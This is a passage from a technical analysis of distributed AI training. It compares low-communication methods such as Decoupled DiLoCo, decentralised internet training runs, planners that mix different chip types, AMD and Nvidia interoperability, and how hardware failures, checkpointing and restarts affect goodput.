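| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer often updated the model from a single learner, and vision scores fell by almost a third. Goodput did not reflect this drop, because every chip was busy. With the grace window, the chips stayed busy and the scores were close to those of the run that waited for every learner.

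An 18% difference in speed is small compared with the differences in many mixed fleets, and the experiment used only 26 billion tokens. It shows that learners with moderately different speeds can train a model together, but not that a learner several times slower than the rest would help.

### A million simulated chips

Google simulated chip failures in fleets of up to 2.4 million chips and calculated how much of the chips' time would go into useful steps. The elastic baseline in the table can drop a group of chips after a failure and continue with the rest, but all training pauses while it reorganises. The inelastic baseline can't continue without the missing chips.

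| Simulated chips | Inelastic data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Douillard's chart compares Decoupled DiLoCo's 88% at 1.2 million chips with the inelastic baseline's 27%, a more than threefold difference in useful work. The elastic baseline's 58% is the fairer comparison, since Google had already described elastic training for Gemini 2.5. Against that baseline, Decoupled DiLoCo would do about 1.5 times as much useful work.

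Even that advantage depends on an assumed rate of one failure per chip per year. At that rate, a fleet of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Meta reports less than a fifth of that rate for its Prometheus cluster.

If each chip failed a fifth as often as Google assumed, 1.2 million chips would have as many failures as 240,000 chips at Google's rate, because the simulation calculates the fleet's time between failures by dividing the time per chip by the number of chips. The table suggests that elastic data parallelism would then reach about 83% goodput and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners about 97%. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 14, and the extra useful work from about 50% to 17%, which is still a large gain for a fleet that costs tens of billions of dollars.

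The gain would be smaller at the sizes developers use today. For 150,000 chips, the table gives 98% compared with 88%, even with yearly failures. The results assume that all chips run at constant speed and that reorganising takes only tens of seconds. Slower reorganisation would hurt the elastic baseline more, because each pause stops all of its chips.

Google simulated the failures but trained real models to measure their effect on quality. It used thousands of chips and reduced the batch whenever the simulation removed some of them. It trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with the failures expected for 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 with elastic data parallelism. Decoupled DiLoCo's higher goodput therefore didn't come with an obvious loss of quality at this size.

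### Core Automation's two-site run

In November 2026 the company Core Automation reportedly trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles (about 14,500 km) apart. The sites had different GPUs and a 25 Gb/s link between them.

A 16-bit copy of the gradients for such a model is 64 GB, which takes about 20 seconds to send at that speed, plus a delay of at least 72 ms from the fibre. An exchange at every step would leave the chips idle most of the time unless the steps were very long, but an exchange every 100 steps would add only about 0.2 seconds per step on average.

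The run more closely matches the problem of scattered, mixed hardware than Google's 12-billion-parameter test did, because the model was larger, the sites were farther apart, and they used different chips. Its efficiency depends on throughput and model quality rather than on distance or bandwidth. Throughput here means how many tokens per second the two sites processed together, compared with each working alone, and quality means how the model compares with one trained on the same data at a single site.

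### Open runs over the internet

Other groups have trained models over the public internet on computers owned by many different people. An early example was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The computers training it sent their updates in 8-bit form, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

The model in *Covenant-72B* (2026) is much larger, with 72 billion parameters. Anyone could contribute chips to the run and join or leave at any time. Contributors used SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo that exchanges heavily compressed updates, and an automatic system checked and rewarded their work. The paper reports that the model is "broadly competitive" with centrally trained models of similar size. This is good evidence that low-communication training can produce a usable model well above Google's test sizes. It is weaker evidence about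 efficiency, because comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Pluralis Research's Agora system divides the model into seven pipeline stages, and each contributor's machine holds only one. DiLoCo, by contrast, needs a full copy of the model at each site, which would rule out most home computers. In Agora, several machines hold copies of the same stage. Coordinating programs called trainers send each microbatch through one machine per stage, favouring faster machines and avoiding any that have failed.

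Activations therefore have to cross the internet for every microbatch. Uncompressed, each transfer would be 671 million bits and take more than three seconds on a 200 Mb/s connection. Agora restricts the activations to a small set of directions that all stages share, which cuts the traffic about a hundredfold. Machines with copies of the same stage train separately and occasionally average a random sample of their weights. With a 5% sample, each exchange sends about half a billion bits per block of layers, compared with 10 billion for all the weights.

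Avraham and colleagues used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens. The run took 40 days and used 330 contributed machines and a few of the company's own. Most of the machines had consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the loss stayed close to that of a centralised run. In separate tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, training tolerated tenfold differences in hardware speed. Quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging.

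The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second and was 63% as efficient as a centralised run on H100s. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, its MFU was about 22%, compared with about 34% for the centralised run. That efficiency is impressive for home internet connections, but the network's total throughput was small. It did about 8.8 × 10^15 useful operations per second, which is what 22 H100s would deliver at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

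### Does quality hold up at frontier size?

In Google's largest controlled quality comparison, training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 operations. Training Reflection's Beam took about 110 times as many. Luo and colleagues consider mixed chips and unreliable long-distance links still unsolved problems at large scale, and their own tests between universities used models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

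The original DiLoCo experiments provided even weaker evidence. They used models of up to 400 million parameters, and a comment in the online discussion *INTELLECT-1 release* points out that they didn't measure efficiency well. An eight-site run used as much computation in 8,000 steps as the single-site run did in 64,000. After 8,000 steps, the eight-site model had barely begun to recover from a temporary rise in error at the start of the experiment, so readers couldn't tell how much extra computation the eight sites needed.

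Google's researchers argue that Decoupled DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as training gets larger. Their results with eight learners and no failures are:

| Model and training data | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallelism | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
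| 2 billion, 260 billion tokens | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 2 billion, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

More data seems to help. With more data, the 2-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo went from slightly behind data parallelism to slightly ahead on both text and vision tests. The evidence on model size is mixed, since the method was ahead on text at 5 and 9 billion parameters but behind on vision. It also matched data parallelism on mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters, even though each learner can balance the load on its experts only within its own data.

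Most of these differences are too small to mean much. Changing only how the 2-billion-parameter model was divided into fragments moved the text average by one point and the vision average by two. Scores varied even more after further training. On a test of school mathematics, the data-parallel model scored 23.8, while two Decoupled DiLoCo models scored 35.4 and 28.7. On a harder test of general knowledge, the data-parallel model was ahead by about three points.

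A substantial loss of efficiency can also have little effect on benchmark scores. For the 2-billion-parameter model, ten times as much data raised the average text score under data-parallel training by 6.7 points. At that rate, 1.5 times as much data would add only about 1.2 points. Two methods could therefore score within a point of each other even if one needed a third less computation.

### More sites, larger batches and extra tuning

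Epoch AI cites an earlier study of DiLoCo in which training across eight sites instead of one was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating from this, it estimates that training across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as centralised training. The same trend gives a factor of about 1.14 for two sites and 1.8 for 23. These rough figures come from small models, and the penalty may shrink for larger ones.

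Google also saw some drop in performance with more learners. In a small test without failures, the average vision score fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6 with 16, though the average text score didn't change. The researchers expect larger models and more data to reduce the gap.

Even that result needed a new way to combine the learners' work. With ordinary averaging, the 16-learner model scored only 28.2 on vision. The outer gradients of different learners point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. The average of eight is only about 35% as long as each one, and the average of 16 is 25% as long. An outer optimiser tuned for eight learners would therefore take steps that are too small with 16. Google averages the lengths and directions separately, so the combined update keeps its full length.

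A developer also has to choose the outer optimiser's settings, the number of learners and fragments, and the time between exchanges. Small runs can guide those choices, but a mistake in a frontier run could waste months of computing, and conventional training has a much longer track record at that scale.

Batch size is another uncertainty. If eight learners share Epoch's estimated largest useful batch of 1.1 billion tokens, each gets about 140 million per step, which may be too few to keep a very large site busy. Learners might be able to use larger batches because they make many updates between exchanges, but nobody has published a test of this at frontier scale. One of Google's experiments seems to favour DiLoCo. When extra chips made the batch four times larger for half the run, the data-parallel model averaged 52.3 on text evaluations and Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 60.8. The data-parallel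 model's low scores may come from a problem with the evaluation, though, because its validation loss improved in the same run.

Synchronous training may still be the better choice for an operator who can get enough fibre. In Epoch's design for 23 sites, exchanging gradients at every step would add little to the time or the cost. If low-communication training there needed 1.8 times as much computation, the extra computation would cost far more than the fibre. Low-communication training has the greatest advantage where sites have only a few gigabits per second between them, where chips join and leave during the run, or where failures are frequent enough to stop a synchronous run.

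## Combining different chips in one run

Suppose a developer has 800 chips that each do one unit of work per second and 200 older chips that run at half that speed. If every chip gets an equal share of each step, the fast chips finish early and wait for the slow ones, so the 1,000 chips together deliver only 500 units per second. The 800 fast chips would deliver 800 on their own. Dividing the work among all 1,000 chips in proportion to their speed would deliver 900.

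A poor division of the work therefore loses 300 units, when the most the developer could gain is 100. Even with a perfect division, the developer would do better with the fast chips alone if overhead cut the combined speed by more than 11%. Groups of chips that synchronise only occasionally can each run at their own pace, as in Google's mixed-TPU test, but chips in one synchronous run can't.

### Why peak speed is a poor guide

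Developers can't divide the work well from the speeds listed on specification sheets. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on four unnamed types of AI chip, using a separate group of 256 chips for each type.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed, relative to an Nvidia A100 | Memory | Tokens per second per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 to 1 | 96 GB | 136.9 |
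| B | 0.5 to 1 | 64 GB | 143.7 |
| C | below 0.5 | 32 GB | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 | 32 GB | 99.5 |

Chip D has the highest peak speed but was 31% slower than chip B. It has so little memory that the researchers had to move data out to the servers' main memory and split each layer over eight chips, both of which slow training. A developer who divided the work by peak speed would give D at least 1.5 times as much as B, but D should get only about 0.7 times as much based on measured speed.

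This kind of mismatch is common because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth over five years at about 16-fold for speed and less than fivefold for memory. The version of the H100 used in *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) is about three times as fast as an A100 but has 94 GB of memory to the A100's 80 GB, so it can't hold three times as many layers.

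### Uneven layers and uneven batches

Take a 24-layer model and two equal groups of chips. The fast group needs 10 ms per layer to process one microbatch forwards and backwards, and the slow group needs 20 ms. Each step has 16 microbatches. If the groups form a two-stage pipeline, the first microbatch has to pass through both stages, and the other 15 then follow at the pace of the slower stage. Ignoring communication,

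step time = fast stage + slow stage + 15 × the slower of the two.

| Division | Fast stage | Slow stage | Step time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast group alone | 24 layers, 240 ms | unused | 3,840 ms |
| Equal layers | 12 layers, 120 ms | 12 layers, 240 ms | 3,960 ms |
| Layers in proportion to speed | 16 layers, 160 ms | 8 layers, 160 ms | 2,720 ms |
| Fast group has memory for only 14 layers | 14 layers, 140 ms | 10 layers, 200 ms | 3,340 ms |

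With the layers split equally, the pipeline is slower than the fast group alone. The 16–8 split is 41% faster than the fast group and close to the ideal of 2,560 ms. It falls short of the ideal because the pipeline takes time to fill and drain. The memory limit in the last row makes each step 23% longer than with the 16–8 split, but in this case the fast group couldn't have held the whole model by itself.

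The developer could instead give each group a full copy of the model and divide the batch unevenly. If the fast group takes 11 microbatches and the slow group takes five, they finish in 2,640 ms and 2,400 ms. The groups then have to exchange gradients and weight them by the amount of data each group processed, because a plain average would make each sequence on the slow chips count 2.2 times as much as one on the fast chips.

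Splitting the batch among chips divides the work more finely than splitting the layers does. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model has five layers per pipeline stage, so moving one layer changes a stage's load by 20%. DeepSeek-V3's batch, by contrast, has at least 251 times as many sequences as the model has layers. Giving some chips a larger share of the batch also takes no extra memory, because they process it as more microbatches of the same size.

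One test used two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B with the same memory, one about 1.2 times as fast as the other. When existing planners divided only the layers, the slowest chip took about 1.3 times as long as the fastest for a small model, and nearly twice as long for one with 175 billion parameters. Without memory limits, the ratio would have stayed between 1.09 and 1.13. The drawback of uneven batches is that copies of the model with different internal layouts store their gradients in pieces of different sizes, which the system has to match up before combining them.

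Most real plans use both methods. *HexiScale* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with three A800s, three RTX 4090s and two RTX 3090s in separate machines. The A800s are linked to one another at 200 GB/s, the 3090s at only 16 GB/s. A conventional plan treats all eight GPUs alike and takes an estimated 41.5 seconds per step. The uneven plan takes 25.6 seconds. It uses tensor parallelism only on the A800s, gives the slower machines fewer layers, and sends more of the batch to the faster of two pipelines. In a real test on 40 GPUs, switching off uneven layers cut throughput by 11%, and switching off uneven batches cut it by 10%.

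The order of the stages matters too. Early stages hold activations for more microbatches at once, so Tang and colleagues put the chips with the most memory first. In tests of the Tangram planner, Tao, Silvestre and colleagues (*TANGRAM*, 2026) found that putting A100s rather than H100s at the front of the pipeline raised one model's step time from 23 to 54 seconds.

Training is sometimes faster when stages have unequal computing times, unlike those in the 16–8 split. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Poseidon*, prove that there is always a best plan in which, among chips of the same type, the number of layers per stage rises and then falls along the pipeline. Early stages are short of memory, and late stages wait longest for their first microbatch, so extra layers in late stages lengthen the step. Chen and colleagues also found that the usual formula for step time, which has the same form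 as the one above, can be wrong by a factor of 1.32 because it leaves out the overlap between communication and computation.

### What the planning systems have shown

There are far too many possible plans to check one by one. Chen and colleagues estimate that checking every plan for 48 chips of three types would take more than 5,000 years. Researchers have therefore built planners that measure each chip's performance on a few layers, predict the step time of many plans and choose the best.

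The five systems here divide the work differently:

- HexiScale varies layers, batches and the degree of tensor parallelism.
- Zorse keeps only a small part of each stage in the chips' memory at a time and holds the rest in the servers' main memory. Fast chips can then take more layers.
- Tangram sorts the chips into uniform "islands", uses an ordinary planner for each island, and joins the islands in a pipeline.
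- Poseidon uses the same layout for every copy of the model and searches for the best number of layers in each stage.
- H2 uses one type of chip per stage. It varies the number of layers and decides for each type whether to recompute activations to save memory.

| System | Chips in real tests | Mix | Compared with | Throughput ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HexiScale | 48 and 56, among others | H800 and H20; or RTX 3090, 4090 and A800 | other planners for mixed chips | 1.5 to 2.4 |
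| HexiScale | 32 to 56 | RTX 3080 Ti, 3090, 4090; A800 | uniform A800 clusters with similar total peak speed | 0.83 on average |
| Zorse | 20 to 128 | H100, A100, A10G, V100, T4 | the best of three other systems on the same mix | 1.03 to 2.6 |
| Tangram | 8 to 16 | H100, A100, V100, T4 | other planners for mixed chips | up to 2.3 |
| Tangram | 12 | four A100s, eight V100s | the four A100s alone | 1.6 |
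| Poseidon | 16 to 56 | three Huawei Atlas models; or A100, RTX 4090 and 3090 | two other planners for mixed chips | 1.05 to 2.76 |
| H2 | 768 to 2,432 | two to four types | sum of the uniform groups, each training separately | 0.77 to 1.16 |

Most of the large gains were measured against other mixed setups, so they show that planning matters but not that mixing chips is worthwhile. Some of the competing planners were also weak. On mixtures of T4s and V100s, Tangram was on average 2.1 times as fast as two planners designed for mixed chips, but only 1.4 times as fast as Aceso, which ignores the differences between chips. Aceso outperformed the two specialised planners because it could recompute activations to save memory.

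The comparison with uniform A800 clusters is more informative. HexiScale's mixed clusters had similar total peak speed but less memory, and their throughput was 17% lower on average over ordinary Ethernet links. The gap was much larger when Yan and colleagues gave the uniform clusters a faster network.

In one Tangram test, adding eight 32 GB V100s to four A100s cut the step time from 32 to 20 seconds, a speedup of 1.6. The peak speeds in *Zorse* imply a maximum speedup of 1.8, so the mixed cluster reached 89% of that. Adding four more V100s, with 16 GB each and slow links to the other machines, didn't reduce the step time. In another test, the best plan used only the V100s and left all the T4s idle.

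In one of Guo and colleagues' clusters, four H100s and 16 A100s together reached 5,282 TFLOP/s on a 33-billion-parameter model. That is more than the peak of all the A100s (4,992) or all the H100s (3,956). The 5,282 includes arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory, but neither type alone would come close to its peak in practice, so mixing them helped. Results were worse on a cluster of 128 weaker GPUs in two regions, where the same model ran at only 15% of peak.

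### H2's thousand-chip test

H2 is the only one of the five with real tests on more than 128 chips. With 256 each of chips A, B and C, it reached 109% of the sum of the three groups' separate speeds. Adding 256 of chip D gave 104%.

A mixed cluster can have higher throughput than its chip types would have in total on separate runs, because memory limits each type when it trains alone. Chip B, for example, normally has to recompute activations or split its layers more finely. In a mixed pipeline, chip A can run the early stages, which need the most memory, and chip B can run the later ones without doing either.

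These results depend on the batch size. Tang and colleagues used a batch of 2 million tokens for each separate group and 6 or 8 million for the combined clusters. When the combined clusters also used 2 million, the three-type cluster fell to 90% of the sum and the four-type cluster to 77%.

The measured speeds imply that adding the 256 D chips raised throughput by about 22,600 tokens per second with the larger batches, or 89% of their throughput when used alone. With the batch fixed at 2 million tokens, they added only 9,600, or 38%. Some of that loss would occur without mixing, since a uniform cluster also loses efficiency when it divides the same batch among more chips. But a developer who has already reached the largest useful batch can't avoid the loss by raising the batch size.

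### Connecting chips from different makers

HexiScale works only with Nvidia chips, which all exchange data through the same library, NCCL. AMD's library, RCCL, offers similar functions, but the two can't exchange data directly. The usual solution is to keep tensor and data parallelism among chips from one maker and send only pipeline traffic between makers, since that requires just simple transfers from one chip to another.

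The transfers can take two routes. In the simpler one, the sending chip copies its data to its server's main memory, the server's processor sends it over the network, and the receiving server copies it into its own chip. The direct route uses RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets the network card read and write the chips' memory without those extra copies.

In Tang and colleagues' tests, the direct route cut delay by a factor of 1.8 to 16, depending on message size. Pairing each chip with the nearest network card also raised bandwidth by 74 to 90%. The effect on a whole run was smaller because the chips could compute during many of the transfers. On 1,408 chips of two types, routing data through the processors made each step 10% longer, while dividing the layers evenly made it 26% longer. A 10% slowdown would still cancel almost all the benefit of the 200 older chips in the opening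 example.

In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested both routes between a server with eight Nvidia H200s and one with eight AMD MI325Xs. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, giving the Nvidia chips slightly more layers. With the direct route, the mixed cluster reached 98.2% of the Nvidia server's throughput on the larger model and 94.4% on the smaller one. The route through the processors was substantially slower.

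The mixed cluster had 16 chips and the Nvidia server had eight, so the meaning of the 98% figure depends on whether it compares total throughput or throughput per chip. If it compares total throughput, adding eight AMD chips made training slightly slower. It more likely compares throughput per chip, because the researchers say they chose the layers to maximise that and expected the mixed result to fall between the Nvidia and AMD results. In that case, the cluster achieved about 98 to 99.5% of the two servers' combined speed.

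That would be an excellent result, but the case was easy because the setup had only two machines and the AMD server was only about 3 to 8% slower than the Nvidia one. Even so, training often hung during development, and the researchers had to debug it extensively to make it stable.

### Numerical differences and number formats

Different chips can also give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Computers round after each operation, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends on the order in which they are added, and that order varies between makers' software. Tang and colleagues checked this by training a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chips and on an A100. The loss differed from the A100's by an average of 0.4 to 0.6% on chips A, B and C, and by 1.2% on chip D. They accepted differences below 1.5%.

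Those averages ignore the direction of the difference, so they don't show whether any chip would produce a worse model. They also cover only 300 steps, which is a very short run. Hu and colleagues' mixed cluster had nearly the same loss curve as each maker's chips alone, but over only 500 steps. Neither test rules out a small difference that builds up over a long run.

Number formats can have a much larger effect on speed. Suppose a fleet has 800 H100s and 200 of AMD's MI250X, which runs no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit.

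| Plan | Combined peak, thousand TFLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| H100s alone, 8-bit | 1,583 |
| All chips, 16-bit | 868 |
| H100s in 8-bit, MI250Xs in 16-bit | 1,660 |

Using 16-bit throughout would keep the arithmetic consistent but nearly halve the peak speed compared with an 8-bit run. Letting each chip type use its fastest format would add only 5% to the H100s' peak, and the developer would have to check that the model still trains well when different layers use different precision. The Zorse and Tangram tests used 16-bit, so their results don't cover mixed formats. The best division of layers would also change with the format, because the MI250X falls further behind the H100 in 8-bit.

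### Meta's work on AMD GPUs

Software can affect speed as much as the choice of chip does. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta adapted its training software to AMD's MI350X after years of tuning it for Nvidia chips. Meta has used tens of thousands of MI350Xs to train recommendation models, which predict what users will click on.

Tools can translate most Nvidia code for AMD chips, and Meta uses AI agents to fix what fails to compile. But translated code isn't necessarily fast. For example, Nvidia chips run threads in groups of 32 and AMD chips run them in groups of 64, so code written for groups of 32 may use AMD chips poorly. Meta also changed the models to suit the hardware. AMD's MI350X has 288 GB of memory, compared with 180 GB on Nvidia's B200. The extra memory allowed larger batches and less recomputation, which made training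 20% faster.

Together, the changes made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port. A planner that measured these chips before the tuning could have given them a third less work than they can handle. Zhang and colleagues name two remaining weaknesses in matrix multiplication. AMD's library is less mature for unusual matrix sizes, and the MI350X has to emulate TF32, a number format that the B200 supports in hardware.

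After tuning, AMD's MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's throughput across Meta's main models. But Meta limits the B200 to 750 W and the MI350X to 1,000 W, so if both chips run at these limits, the MI350X does about 24% less work per watt. Its links to other chips in the same server are also slower, at 538 GB/s versus 900 GB/s, which would matter more for large language models that rely on tensor parallelism. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but hasn't yet published a detailed analysis of their performance.

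The 101% figure compares AMD runs with Nvidia runs, so it isn't evidence about mixing the two in one job. It is better evidence for running each job on one maker's chips. Meta says one benefit of a varied fleet is that it can match each model to the most suitable chips.

### When to include older chips

A developer should include the older chips only if the mixed run is faster than the best run without them. Let F be the measured speed of the better chips alone, S the speed that the older ones would add under a perfect division, and e the share of that combined speed that the mixed run achieves. Mixing makes the run faster when

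e × (F + S) > F.

In the opening example, e has to exceed 800 ÷ 900, or 89%. At HexiScale's 83%, the mixed run would deliver 747 units, so the developer should leave the older chips out. With 800 older chips instead of 200, the combined speed would be 1,200 units, and e would only have to exceed 67%. In general, mixing helps only if the older chips' share of the combined speed is larger than the share that mixing wastes, so a small number of old chips is rarely worth adding.

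The developer should time each type of chip on the actual model, in the number format the run will use, because peak speeds aren't good enough for this calculation. The next step is to time a short mixed run at the intended batch size. If some chips add nothing, as with Tangram's last four V100s, the developer can drop that group and keep the others. Older chips with plenty of memory are worth testing even if they are slow, because they may take some of the load off faster chips that are short of memory.

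Even if a mixed run passes this test, the older chips may be more useful elsewhere. If the mixed run achieves 95% of its combined speed, it delivers 855 units, and the 200 older chips add 55. In a separate job that suits them, such as smaller experiments or serving users, they could deliver up to 100. Adding them to the main run would shorten 100 days of training to about 94, which may be worthwhile if the developer is in a hurry or the chips would otherwise sit idle.

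## Failures, restarts and lost time

Every chip added to a synchronous run is another part that can stop all the others. If chips fail independently and at the same rate,

job's time between interruptions = time between interruptions per chip ÷ number of chips.

Meta's Prometheus cluster has one failure per 47,000 GPU-hours, which is more than five years of continuous running for one GPU. At that rate, a job on 100,000 of these GPUs would stop on average about every 28 minutes. Because failures arrive at random, the job would get through a full hour without one only about 12% of the time.

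In a mixed fleet, the failure rates of the different chips add up. Suppose 80,000 GPUs each average 47,000 hours between interruptions, and another 20,000 each average 10,000 hours. The first group would stop the job about 1.7 times an hour and the second group twice an hour, so the smaller group would cause more than half of the interruptions. Together, they would stop the job about every 16 minutes.

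The same calculation works for other parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour.

### What large jobs have recorded

The best-known record is from Meta's 54-day run for Llama 405B. Lockwood's notes on Meta's data list 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* attributes 148 of the 419 unplanned ones to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Network switches and cables caused 35. Hardware's total share depends on how the interruptions are classified. Meta (2025) puts it at over 66%, while *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives 78%. Despite the interruptions, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on effective training.

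Multiplying the time between interruptions by the number of GPUs makes it possible to compare runs of different sizes.

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Interval at 100,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 405B, Meta | 16,384 | 3.1 h | 51,000 | 30 min |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 h | 83,000 | 50 min |
| Dense model, ByteDance | 9,600 | 13.9 h | 134,000 | 80 min |
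| Mixture-of-experts model, ByteDance | 9,600 | 7.7 h | 74,000 | 44 min |
| Beam, Reflection | 6,144 | 5.1 h | 31,000 | 19 min |

The ByteDance figures exclude engineers' deliberate restarts, while Reflection's figures include all 103 recoveries reported in *Beam Model Technical Report*, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Still, a fourfold range is too wide for a planner to rely on another organization's figure.

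The age of the hardware is one reason for the range. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on newly introduced accelerators, where a six-hour recovery can lose a 2,048-chip job more than 12,000 chip-hours. Zhang and colleagues report that the training-failure rate of Meta's AMD MI350Xs has more than halved from its peak, as engineers fixed faults that appeared only at scale.

The formula can also underestimate how often larger jobs are interrupted. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per chip, a 100,000-GPU job would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* puts the actual interval at 18 minutes, which means the rate per chip was nearly three times as high.

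### What happens after a fault

The table divides an interruption into five stages. The times come from Meta's paper on 100,000 GPUs and from Wan and colleagues at ByteDance.

| Stage | What has to happen | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Monitoring software notices the fault | 2 to 60 s with regular checks; 10 to 60 min if the job waits for a timeout |
| Location | Software or engineers find the faulty machine | 2 to 15 min with a clear error; sometimes hours without one |
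| Replacement | The job gets another machine | up to 5 min through the cloud scheduler; much less with a standby |
| Reloading | The chips reconnect, load a checkpoint and run a slow first step | several minutes at 98,000 GPUs |
| Repeated work | The run redoes the steps since the checkpoint | half the checkpoint interval on average |

Meta has largely automated the search for the faulty machine. When a job hangs, a tool traces which GPUs are waiting for which others until it reaches the one blocking them. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

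Reloading is harder to speed up because part of it takes longer in a larger job. Setting up connections among 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while doing so among 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, while a normal step takes 20 seconds.

A synchronous restart on 100,000 GPUs took Meta up to 10 minutes in total. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time, if the 18 minutes include the restart. If they count only training, the share is 18 ÷ 28, or 64%. Neither percentage accounts for time spent repeating lost work.

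### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint more often reduces repeated work but interrupts training more. Let s be the time that training pauses for each save, T the time between saves, and M the time between interruptions. Saving takes up a share s/T of the time. A fault strikes halfway between two saves on average, so repeated work takes up T/(2M). The total is

share lost = s/T + T/(2M),

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. That gives

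best interval = √(2sM), and share lost = √(2s/M).

With 28 minutes between interruptions, the best interval is 5.3 minutes for a 30-second save and about one minute for a one-second save.

| Time between saves | Share lost, 30-second save | Share lost, 1-second save |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 min | 52% | 3% |
| 5.3 min | 19% | 10% |
| 15 min | 30% | 27% |

Faster saving helps little unless the developer also saves more often. At 15-minute intervals, cutting the save time from 30 seconds to one second recovers only three percentage points, because nearly all the lost time is spent repeating work.

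Only the pause in training counts as s, not the time it takes to write the whole checkpoint. Wan and colleagues tested a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs, where an ordinary save paused training for 13 seconds and ByteDance's system paused it for only 0.02 seconds. ByteDance's system copies the state to the servers' main memory while training continues, and sends backups to other machines when the network is free. Saving after every step slowed training by less than 1% with this system and by more than half with the ordinary method.

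Meta's earlier study of its research clusters combined several of these costs into an estimator of ETTR. It also checked its failure projections against jobs of up to 4,000 GPUs. Leaving out time in the queue, a simplified version is

ETTR ≈ 1 − s/T − (R + T/2)/M,

where R is the time from a fault to the resumption of training. Take one-second saves at the best interval, a 10-minute restart and 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. The estimate is 95% for 10,000 GPUs but only 61% for 100,000. Cutting the restart to three minutes would raise the second figure to 86%.

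Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that failures won't practically constrain the size of training runs. Checkpointing overhead is consistent with this, since even a million GPUs would lose only about 6% of their time if they saved after every 20-second step with a 0.02-second pause. But there would be a failure every 2.8 minutes, so a synchronous job that took 10 minutes to restart would hardly ever finish restarting before the next failure. A run that large would need either much faster restarts or a way to keep most of the chips training after a fault.

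### ByteDance's ByteRobust

ByteDance's ByteRobust is the best-documented system for shortening these interruptions. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs on the company's platform. That is about one incident for every 14 jobs, so most of the jobs must have been small or short.

Errors in code running on the GPUs made up 36% of the incidents, and deliberate restarts to change code or data made up 17%. About one in ten incidents gave no clear signal, and in these the job most often hung, but sometimes slowed down or produced invalid numbers. ByteDance engineers once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a hang manually.

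Even a clear error may not identify the cause. In one month, jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 illegal memory accesses, which broken memory can cause. Engineers traced 41 of them to users' code and 21 to hardware or other infrastructure.

ByteRobust therefore tries to get training going again before anyone has found the exact cause:

1. If a check points clearly to one machine, the system replaces it.
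2. If not, the system tests the GPUs and network. If they pass, it assumes the fault was temporary and restarts the job unchanged.
3. If the job fails again, the system goes back to an earlier version of the code.
4. If that fails too, it reruns a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines to find the faulty one.

In 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs, replacing a machine resolved 33% of failures, and restarting the job unchanged resolved another 23%. About 1% needed the reruns.

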